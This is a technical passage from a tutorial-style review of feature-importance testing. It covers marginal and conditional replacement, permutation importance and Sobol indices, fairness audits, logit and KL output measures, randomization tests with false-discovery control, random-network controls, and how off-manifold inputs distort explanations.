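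For the opposite case, they used measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. Conditional values share the credit among correlated genes, so one of the 40 can still rank highly when the model picks a gene correlated with it instead.

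Chen and colleagues achieved much the same effect by changing the model. They trained an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated columns, and marginal values then recovered more true genes than they had with the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For linear models, at least, a researcher who wants to share credit among correlated columns may not need conditional replacement.

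Frye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The conditional Shapley values of the original forest agreed with these results because, if a model's predictions match the true probabilities, its conditional average is the best possible prediction from the kept answers alone.

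### Two bits that always agree

The following example, constructed for illustration, extends the two-bit case with a model that behaves strangely when the bits differ:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3 \cdot [x_1 \ne x_2].$$

The bracket is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The data contain only $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, in equal numbers.

| Input | Output | In the data? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
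| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 4 | No |
| (0, 1) | 3 | No |

A tester who starts at $(0, 0)$ and measures the mean squared output change gets the following results.

| What the tester replaces | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 8 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both, drawn together from the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A marginal draw for $x_1$ is 0 half the time, which changes nothing, and 1 half the time, which produces the input $(1, 0)$ and an output of 4. The mean squared change is therefore $(0 + 16)/2 = 8$. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $(0 + 9)/2 = 4.5$. Both values are nonzero, so the function depends on each bit, but they are large mainly because of the penalty for a mismatch. On real data the output is always 0 or 1, so a squared change can't exceed 1.

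Even the ranking depends on the penalty. At $(1, 1)$, replacing $x_1$ gives a mean squared change of 2 and replacing $x_2$ gives 4.5, so $x_2$ now looks more important. A developer could change the marginal results by replacing the 3 with any other number, without affecting any prediction on real data.

The conditional zeros have a different cause. In the data, $x_1$ is always 0 when $x_2 = 0$, so a tester who keeps $x_2 = 0$ can only replace $x_1$ with the value it already had. Because each bit determines the other, the test would return zero for any function of these two bits. A zero here therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the replaced bit.

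Replacing the pair together produces $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, and the output changes by 1 half the time, so the mean squared change is 0.5. This shows that the output depends on the information the bits share, without creating an impossible input. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same result here because the tester replaces both bits, leaving no original value for the new ones to match.

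Real data cannot show which bit the function reads, because $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1 x_2$ and $f$ all return 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(1, 1)$, the only inputs that occur. Short of inspecting the code, the tester can tell them apart only by running the model on the impossible inputs $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, as marginal replacement does. For the function $x_1$, it gives 0.5 for the first bit and 0 for the second, and for $x_2$ it gives 0 and 0.5. However, the size of the response is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

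Correlations in real tables are rarely this perfect, but the same comparison is still useful. If the marginal change is large for each of two correlated columns but small for the pair, this suggests that the model is reacting to the mismatch between them.

### The link to total indices

Statisticians who study computer simulations have a measure of importance that is nearly the same as the mean squared change. The *total index* of column $j$, also called the total Sobol' index, is the average variance that remains in the output after all the other columns are fixed. In Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, it takes the form

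$$\tau_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X_j', X_{-j}) - f(X)\right)^2\right],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the columns except $j$, and $X_j'$ is a new value drawn conditionally on them. Drawing $X_j'$ marginally gives a different index, $\tau_j'$, which is zero only if the model does not depend on the column.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that permutation importance is twice the index $\tau_j'$ under ordinary shuffling, and twice the index $\tau_j$ under shuffling that respects the other columns. The proof assumes squared error loss and a model that predicts perfectly. Such a model has no error on the original rows, so the rise in loss after a shuffle is the mean squared change in its output.

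For the two-bit model, averaging over both real inputs gives a permutation importance of 5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$, so the marginal indices are 2.5 and 2.25. Both conditional indices are zero, because the output doesn't vary once either bit is fixed.

A less extreme case is a linear formula with ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first two inputs both have a weight of 1. When they are independent, $2\tau_j$ is 0.1667 for each. When their correlation is 0.9 and their weights are unchanged, it falls to 0.0332, about a fifth as much, because each input adds less to the other. The marginal version stays at 0.1667 because it depends only on the weight and the input's own variance.

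*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that, for squared error and the best possible model, the conditional index equals the rise in error when an analyst removes the column and trains the best model without it. In the two-bit case, removing one column does not raise the error as long as the other stays. The conditional index is therefore useful for deciding which measurements a researcher could stop collecting, but it is a poor guide to which ones the current model uses.

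### Which replacement suits which purpose

Marginal replacement is usually the better choice for debugging. An engineer may want to know whether a loan model still uses a postcode column after a fix, or what will happen if a sensor fails and sends random readings. The sensor test needs mismatched inputs because the failure would produce them. If the engineer wants to know why the model made a mistake on a real record, a large change in output under marginal replacement only suggests a possible cause, and the engineer should check whether the effect persists when correlated columns change together.

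A fairness audit needs more than one test because, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out, auditors also have to look for proxies, columns closely related to a protected characteristic such as sex. Marginal replacement can show whether the model responds to the sex column itself. But replacing sex conditionally on all the other columns is a poor test for proxies, because the better the proxies are, the less the new value can differ from the old one. With perfect proxies, the two values would always be the same and the model would score zero.

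To look for indirect dependence, the auditor should instead keep only sex and replace everything else with values drawn conditional on it. The result, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{\text{sex}}]$, is the model's average output for men or for women, which the auditor can calculate from real records without replacing anything. This works even if sex is not an input to the model. If the averages differ, the model fails the demographic parity standard described earlier, but the difference doesn't show which columns cause it or whether the model is unlawful.

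A marginal score of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores a protected column, such as race. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on such a column for real records but behave differently on unrealistic ones. Their developers can tune the behaviour on unrealistic records so that the marginal Shapley value of race is zero.

Retraining can also change the outcome of an audit. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed, SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half. Switching to conditional Shapley values does not solve this if the two features have equal causal effects. An audit of one trained model is therefore valid only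 for that model, and the auditor should repeat it after retraining.

For scientific inference, conditional replacement is the safer way to test whether a column adds information about the target beyond the other columns. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, a nonzero conditional importance implies that the column adds such information, even if the model is imperfect. This holds for the exact importance, but a poor estimate of the conditional distribution can still produce a false positive. An importance of zero is harder to interpret because a model can ignore an informative column.

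The *Guide* calls marginal permutation unsuitable for answering the same question, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree. They argue that the best possible model does not depend on a column that adds nothing, so shuffling that column has no effect. Their proof assumes that no column is an exact function of the others, so it does not cover cases like the two bits.

A simulation in the *Guide* suggests that this theory can fail for real models. The data include a column $x_1$ and a near copy, $x_2$, both unrelated to the target. A linear model trained on 7,000 rows explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data but had learned the useless term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Like the $x_1 - x_2$ model described earlier, this term cancels on real rows but not after a shuffle, so marginal permutation rated both columns as relevant. Conditional permutation correctly identified the only column that added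 information beyond the rest. The proof by Reyero Lobo and colleagues covers models as they approach the best possible one, and with near-duplicate columns even a very accurate model may not be close enough.

Conditional importance can also be too strict for exploratory research, because a researcher who relied on it could discard both genes when two carry the same information about a disease. Researchers can avoid this by testing correlated genes as a group or by using a method that shares credit among them, like the ones Chen and colleagues used on the leukaemia data.

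*Relative feature importance*, which *xplainfi* (2026) includes among its methods for the statistical language R, is a compromise between marginal and conditional replacement. The researcher draws new values that preserve the column's correlations with a chosen group of columns, without taking the other columns into account. An empty group gives marginal replacement, and a group of all the other columns gives conditional replacement. A doctor could use this method to find out whether an expensive blood test adds anything to two cheap ones, by drawing new results for the expensive test that fit the results of the cheap ones. But a nonzero result may still come from breaking the expensive test's correlations with columns outside the group, so the doctor would need to check for such correlations before ordering the test.

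## Measuring the output change and testing it against chance

After running the model on the altered inputs, the tester has to measure how much the output changed and judge whether chance could have produced the change. A poor measure can hide a large change, and a tester who checks many parts will probably find some that seem important only by chance.

### Output measures

A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$, where $\ell$ is its logit minus the other class's logit. The table shows the effect of a replacement that lowers $\ell$ by 5 from three starting values. The loss is $-\ln p$, assuming the first class is correct.

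| Logit difference | Probability | Does the label flip? | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 5 | 0.99995 → 0.993 | No | 0.007 |
| 2.5 → −2.5 | 0.924 → 0.076 | Yes | 2.5 |
| −5 → −10 | 0.007 → 0.00005 | No | 5.0 |

The same shift in the logits changes the probability by less than 0.01 in the first and last rows and by 0.85 in the middle row. In the first row the probability is *saturated*, meaning it is so close to 1 that removing a lot of evidence barely lowers it. The loss saturates only when the model is confidently right. It rises steeply once the model is wrong, so a few inputs that the model already misclassified can dominate an average.

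Saturation also hides evidence against the answer. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.999, replacing a part that counted against "dog" can raise that probability by at most 0.001. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about activation patching, which replaces values inside a network instead of parts of its input. In an experiment on how a language model recalls facts, the paper used a ratio to measure how strongly the effect concentrated on the subject's last token. The ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference.

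In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Adding 2 to a logit always raises the logit difference by 2, but it can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

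The logit difference requires the tester to name a rival class, and it misses changes in any other class. It can also change because the replacement has damaged the model and pushed all its outputs towards equality, so the tester should look at both logits separately. A single logit is not a safe substitute. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can change without affecting the output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) deals with this in multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change across the four options. It also checks whether the correct answer has the highest logit, which can happen simply because the others fell.

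Counting label flips can miss parts that matter. If five parts each add 1 to a logit difference of 5, replacing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. If other parts counted against the answer and lowered the difference to 0.5, replacing any of the five would flip the label. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of flipped predictions and the fractional fall in logit difference, and argues that the fractional fall is the better measure of a patch's success. Flips are still the right measure when only the decision matters, such as whether to approve a loan.

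All these measures can miss changes among the other classes. Suppose the probabilities for dog, wolf and fox go from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). The label and the probability of "dog" are unchanged, but the model's second choice is now different. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{p'_c} = 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 0.19.$$

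This measure is zero only if every probability stays the same, but it has no sign and includes shifts that may be irrelevant to the tester's question.

### Output change and accuracy change

Many of a model's outputs can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and replacing the backgrounds makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct. Accuracy is still 80%, although 20 labels changed.

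Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$, the loss with the part scrambled divided by the ordinary loss, so it misses this kind of change. In the photograph example, the error rate is 20% before and after, so the reliance is exactly 1. A value of 1 therefore means that the model's average loss doesn't depend on the part, though its outputs may.

Reliance can be below 1. Suppose a model predicts $x_1$ when the truth is $-x_1$, and $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is 4 on ordinary inputs and 2 after scrambling, so the reliance is 0.5. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1 and a reliance of 1. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model's reliance is below 1, there is often a better model with a reliance of 1.

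The ratio can exaggerate small changes in very accurate models. A rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.03 gives a reliance of 3, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 1.2. Fisher and colleagues note that most of their results would be similar if they used the difference between the losses instead of the ratio. Reporting both losses lets a reader calculate either measure.

To estimate the scrambled loss, they combine the part from each row with the rest of every other row:

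$$\hat e_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \ne i} L\left(y_j, f(x_{1,i}, x_{2,j})\right),$$

where $x_1$ is the part and $x_2$ is everything else. This removes the luck of a single shuffle, but 1,000 rows require 999,000 model runs. A cheaper version splits the data in half and exchanges the part between the two halves, which takes only 1,000 runs.

### Decision-makers that nobody can rerun

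All of this assumes that the tester can run the model on altered inputs. Fisher and colleagues could not do that with COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, so they trained their own models to predict its scores. They then calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race, sex and possible proxies for them among all the models that predicted the scores well. They concluded that these variables were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on the variables as much as COMPAS does.

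*Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) extends the approach to people. An analyst fits a model to a judge's past decisions, scrambles one variable in the model's inputs, and subtracts the model's original loss from its loss on the scrambled inputs. With squared error and the best possible predictor, this difference is never negative, and it is zero only if the average decision does not depend on the variable once the other variables are known.

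Vebman used transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings since 1982 to study how often 21 Justices interrupted advocates. The model for each Justice used the advocate's gender and experience, and whether the Justice later voted for the advocate's side. The models for eleven Justices relied most on gender, seven on the vote and three on experience. Regression coefficients could not have given this ranking, because a change of gender and one more hearing of experience have no common unit.

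But many of the estimates for gender and the vote were very close, and some were negative. The true quantity can't be negative, so those estimates point to errors in the fitted models. The method also attributes to gender the effect of anything correlated with it that the transcripts don't record. Scrambling a fitted model's inputs is therefore weaker evidence about a Justice than scrambling a loan model's inputs is about the loan model itself.

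### The Interpretability Randomization Test

Even with a good measure, a tester needs to know how large a change must be to be unlikely by chance. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) introduces the Interpretability Randomization Test, which compares the original output with the outputs from many replacements.

1. Run the model on the original input and compute a statistic $t$, such as the logit of the predicted class.
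2. For each part, draw $K$ replacements that fit the kept parts. Run the model on each altered input and compute the same statistic, $\tilde t^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde t^{(K)}$.
3. Calculate a p-value for each part:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K + 1}.$$

4. Correct for the number of parts tested, and report the parts whose p-values are small enough.

If 3 of 99 replacements give a score at least as high as the original, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the original as one of the draws. If the original content were just another draw from the replacement distribution, its score would be equally likely to have any of the $K+1$ ranks (leaving ties aside), so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time.

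This version detects only parts that raise the score. A two-sided version tests whether the original score is unusually high or low compared with the scores from the replacements.

The correction is necessary because errors accumulate. With 20 independent tests of irrelevant parts at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Burns and colleagues control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported parts that are false positives. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

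$$\hat p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{N}\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate. The $i$ parts with the smallest p-values are the discoveries. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure covers any kind of dependence but sets a stricter threshold.

### The number of draws

With 20 parts and a target of 5%, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If only one part matters, it has to meet that threshold alone. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so the tester needs

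$$K + 1 \ge \frac{20}{0.05} = 400,$$

or at least 399 draws per part. That makes 7,980 runs on altered inputs, plus one on the original. Even then, a single replacement that matches the original score raises the p-value to 0.005, and the lone discovery disappears. With 999 draws the part can survive one such replacement, and with 1,999 it can survive four.

More discoveries make the threshold easier to meet. If five parts all matter, the threshold for the fifth is 0.0125 and 79 draws can be enough. With 100 draws, no p-value can be below 0.0099, so the test will report either at least four parts or none. A report of none is easy to mistake for a finding that nothing matters.

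The number of draws needed per part grows with the number of parts, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of parts. Testing every word of a 200-word review at the same rate requires 3,999 draws per word, or about 800,000 runs, for one word to count as a discovery when no others do. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure raises the minimum for 20 parts from 399 draws per part to 1,439.

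### One draw per part

Thousands of draws are impractical when each one comes from a large generative model, so Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test. It takes a single replacement for each part and records $z_i = t - \tilde t_i$, the fall in the statistic. If the original content is no different from a replacement, this number is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The test picks the smallest cutoff $z^*$ for which

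$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha,$$

and reports every part at or above it.

Since the numerator is at least 1, the test selects either no parts or at least $1/\alpha$ parts. At a 5% target the minimum is 20, so with 20 parts in total the test selects all of them or none. The test therefore suits large collections. Burns and colleagues ran it on 222 hand-picked patches from 50 photographs at a 20% target and selected 72 of them. They also tested 95,518 word pieces from 1,000 film reviews at a 15% target and selected about 4%, including "terrible" and "disappointed".

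The formal guarantee requires the differences to be independent, which is doubtful for patches of the same photograph. If only the photographs are independent, the upper bound on the rate is $\alpha$ multiplied by the largest number of patches in any one photograph. With five patches per photograph and a target of $\alpha = 20\%$, the bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

### Results on simulated data

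Burns and colleagues checked whether the tests keep to their target by using two models for which they knew which inputs were important. One was a formula with 100 inputs in 50 pairs, where a pair adds to the output only if both members have an absolute value of at least 3. The other was a neural network with 25 inputs, trained to add up their absolute values. Each input had a 30% chance of coming from a bell curve centred on 4. The rest came from the same distribution as the replacements, which was centred on 0 in the independent case. An input counted as important if it came from the curve centred on 4 and could affect the output.

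These are the one-sided results, with a target false discovery rate of 20% and 100 draws for the randomization test. Power is the share of important inputs that a test found.

| Inputs and model | False discoveries, 100 draws | Power, 100 draws | False discoveries, one draw | Power, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, formula | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Independent, network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
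| Correlated, formula | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Correlated, network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

Only one figure, 21.2%, exceeds the target. On the formula with independent inputs, the test with 100 draws had less than half the power of the one-draw test, probably partly because of the number of draws. With 100 inputs and a 20% target, 100 draws cannot produce fewer than five discoveries on a single input vector, and the formula often has only a few important inputs to find. On the formula with correlated inputs, both tests missed almost all the important inputs, so a low false discovery rate doesn't mean that a test is useful.

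The simulations also allowed perfect replacements, because Burns and colleagues knew the distribution behind the data. For photographs, they had to rely on inpainting. In a picture of an airship, the one-draw test correctly selected the airship, but it also selected a patch of plain sky because the inpainting model had filled it in unrealistically. A low p-value shows only that the original differs from the replacements, which can happen because the replacements are poor.

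### Used parts with ordinary values

Burns and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the original output is no more extreme than the outputs from replacements. The more obvious null hypothesis, that replacing the part changes nothing, is useless for a dense neural network. Nearly every input has some connection to the output, so changing a pixel will alter the score at least slightly. With exact arithmetic, the tester could reject "no change at all" for every pixel after one draw.

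As a result, the test detects inputs with surprising values, which aren't necessarily the inputs the model uses. Their neural network adds up the absolute values of all 25 inputs, so it uses every input on every run. Yet the test counts an input as unimportant whenever its value comes from the same distribution as the replacements. For example, if an input is 0.67 and the replacements come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about half the replacements are larger in absolute value, so the p-value is about 0.5. But the root mean squared output change is about 0.62, nearly as large as the input's whole contribution.

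The same thing would happen with a loan applicant who has a typical income. The bank's model may depend heavily on income, but about half the replacements would raise the score and half would lower it, so income would not be significant. That is a reasonable answer to why this applicant's score is unusual, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't rely on income.

If the model ignores a part, every draw gives the original score and the p-value is 1, whereas if it uses a part that happens to have a typical value, the scores vary across draws. The tester should therefore report the spread of the outputs, or the mean squared change, next to the p-value to distinguish the two cases. It also helps to decide in advance how large a change matters, because with enough draws even a trivial difference can become statistically significant.

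### Models that give different answers to the same input

A language model that samples its words may give different answers to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new ones. The effect size is the difference between these two sets of similarities.

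To get a p-value, the tester pools all $2k$ answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the observed one. This needs no further model runs. The tester has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are correlated.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. For GPT-4, four medical roles gave effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, and none was significant. "Comedian" gave 0.32 and was significant, but "child" gave 0.27 and was not. Without a test against chance, an effect size of 0.2 would look like a real change. The output of Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, changed significantly for three of the four medical roles and for none of the four others, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

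Those results apply a threshold of 5% or stricter to each role separately. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction for testing several changes to the same prompt. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with eight roles, a 5% threshold would become 0.00625. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning using that particular similarity score.

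### Random parts and untrained networks as controls

A significant change doesn't show that a part matters more than others, since replacing any region of the same size might have changed the output as much. The tester can check this by replacing $B$ random regions of equal size and counting how many cause at least as large a change as the claimed part. The p-value is again this count plus one, divided by $B+1$, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random regions. The random regions should have the same shape as the claimed part, because replacing forty scattered pixels affects the output differently from replacing a solid block of forty. They should also not overlap the claimed part, or the comparison will include some of the effect being tested.

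Rauba and colleagues choose their controls by meaning. In prompts about patients' risk of heart disease, they changed details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol. The share of harmless changes that test as significant gives a false positive rate for the whole procedure. The best model was Phi-3 when they allowed a rate of 1% and Mistral-7B when they allowed 5%.

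A more radical control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the many tests it ran. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks can have a similar problem that no such correction will fix. It proposes repeating the analysis on copies of the network with random weights, and calculating a p-value from how often a random copy does at least as well as the trained one. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

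The paper tries this on probing, where a researcher trains a simple classifier on a network's internal values to find out what information they contain. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. Much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* similarly reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, had similar quality scores for trained and random networks in many settings.

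In a replacement test, the random-network control can show whether the *pattern* of changes comes from training. A change in a random network's output when noise covers the dog is not a false positive, because that output does depend on the input. If replacing the dog's outline causes the largest change in random networks too, the likely reason is that the outline has strong contrast or covers a large area. Raw changes are hard to compare because random networks may produce outputs on a very different scale. A ratio works better, such as the change from replacing the dog divided by the average change from replacing random regions of equal size.

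*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists alternatives that need less compute than randomising all the weights, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a half-trained version of the network. If randomising a block makes no difference, that block probably isn't where the network learned to respond to the dog.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Two output changes of the same size can have different meanings. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) proposes telling them apart by comparing the original and altered inputs at several stages of visibility. Both inputs start as the same uninformative image, such as a heavy blur, and gradually become clear. At each stage $t$, the tester records the difference $r(t)$ between the model's scores for the two inputs. The last difference, $d = r(1)$, is the ordinary output change for that replacement.

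If $|d| \geq \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold, the differences with the same sign as $d$ count as *evidence* and those with the opposite sign as *contradiction*. If $|d| < \epsilon$, there is no final effect to compare them with, so every difference along the way counts as *fragility*. The three add up to the average size of the response.

Suppose the differences at three stages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Their average size is 0.2, of which 0.133 is evidence and 0.067 is contradiction. For another pair, the differences are 0.3, 0.29 and 0.01. The average size is again 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.02 all of it counts as fragility, because the model reacts to the blurred images and not to the clear ones.

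The main experiment tested 72 image classifiers on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in which researchers have swapped the backgrounds. Lei You compared 8,289 matched cases with nearly equal average responses but different behaviour, such as switching to the class of the new background. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of the three components corresponded to a behaviour that occurred, against 35.0% for the average size alone. That gap overstates the gain, because a single number gives no basis for choosing among three behaviours and 35% is close to guessing. Within narrow bands of response size, the average AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.517 to 0.677.

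The ordinary output change was better than evidence at detecting whether a classifier relies on the background, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.930. This is partly because background reliance was itself defined as a change in the final prediction. Fragility was more useful. Among pairs with almost no final change, it had an AUROC of 0.878 for identifying those that other background distortions would upset, compared with 0.433 for the average size.

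The split between evidence and fragility also depends on how the images become clear. When they appeared patch by patch instead of fading in from a blur, the average response grew by about 80%. Evidence stayed nearly the same, but fragility more than quadrupled. High fragility could come from an unnatural half-revealed image or from a model that is close to switching its output, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The nine-stage version takes 18 model runs per image, so a tester who only needs to know whether a part affects the final output can skip most of them by comparing only the two complete images.

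## How unnatural replacements lead to false conclusions

Training determines a model's outputs only on inputs that resemble the training data. On other inputs, the outputs depend on how that type of model extrapolates, its random starting weights and the training settings. If a replacement makes an input unlike the training data, the output may change or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with the lost information. The test can therefore overrate a part that hardly matters or miss a part that determines the output on every real input.

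A loan example from Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, shows how much freedom training leaves. A bank's model computes the log odds of approval as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and changes the formula to

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{taxes}.$$

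On every real record the last two terms add up to 0.1 × income, so both models make the same decisions, but a replacement test gives very different results for them. In the original model, switching a woman's record to "man" raises the log odds by 1.8, while an extra unit of income raises them by 0.1. In the new model, an extra unit of income without the matching taxes raises them by 400.1, so gender looks negligible by comparison.

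Anders and colleagues chose the large weights deliberately, but real records provide no evidence against them. They argue that real data leave most directions in input space unconstrained in this way, because the data vary in far fewer ways than there are input values. They also prove that for any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another that gives identical outputs on the data manifold but whose gradients match almost any chosen pattern. After rescaling, the mean squared mismatch is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the dimension of the manifold and $D$ is the number of input values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so even if photographs varied in 500 independent ways, the mismatch would be at most about 0.003.

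### Correlated columns that look too important

Hooker and Mentch studied ordinary training, with nobody trying to deceive the tester. They simulated data so that they would know the right answer, using ten columns with values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

They made $x_1$ and $x_2$ either independent or correlated at 0.9, and kept the other columns independent. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 rows at a time, then ranked the columns by permutation importance. The ranking should follow the coefficients, with the first five columns tied.

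When all the columns were independent, all three models gave this ranking. With the correlation, the forest and the neural network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear model's ranking stayed the same because a column's permutation importance in a linear model depends only on its own weight and variance. The linear model also extrapolates correctly to the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates, because the true formula is linear too, but a tester can't count on that with real data.

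More data only partly reduced the overrating. In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. In larger samples, the overrating disappeared if the correlation was weak, but if it was strong, the overrating only shrank and was still present at 5,000 rows, the largest sample they tried. Most extra rows fall where there is already plenty of data, so they add little to the regions that shuffling reaches.

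### Why a forest seems to use an irrelevant column

Hooker and Mentch's second simulation has only two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, again correlated at 0.9. Here $y$ is $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. The 200 training points lie near the diagonal of a square, but shuffling $x_2$ spreads the test points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, as they should. In those corners they also varied with $x_2$, so the test overstated the importance of $x_2$.

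This happens because a decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average $y$ of the training points in each one. At the point (0.9, 0.1), the correct prediction is 0.9, but there are no training points nearby, so the rectangle around it must extend to points farther away. If it extends upwards, it includes points near (0.9, 0.9) and the tree predicts about 0.9. If it extends to the left, it includes points near (0.1, 0.1) and the tree predicts about 0.1.

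Both kinds of tree occur because $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$. A split on $x_2$ separates high values of $y$ from low ones almost as well, and forests usually consider only a random selection of columns at each split. If a quarter of the trees have the second kind of rectangle, the forest predicts

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

Moving $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore lowers the prediction by about 0.2. The forest does depend on $x_2$, since some of its trees split on it, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x_2$ affects $y$ or that it has much influence on the forest's predictions for real rows.

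Neural networks' errors vary more between training runs than those of forests, which tend to make the same error every time. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions disagreed much more away from the diagonal. In a corner with no data, one network may predict too high a value and another too low. Permutation importance counts errors in either direction, so $x_2$ can look important in both networks.

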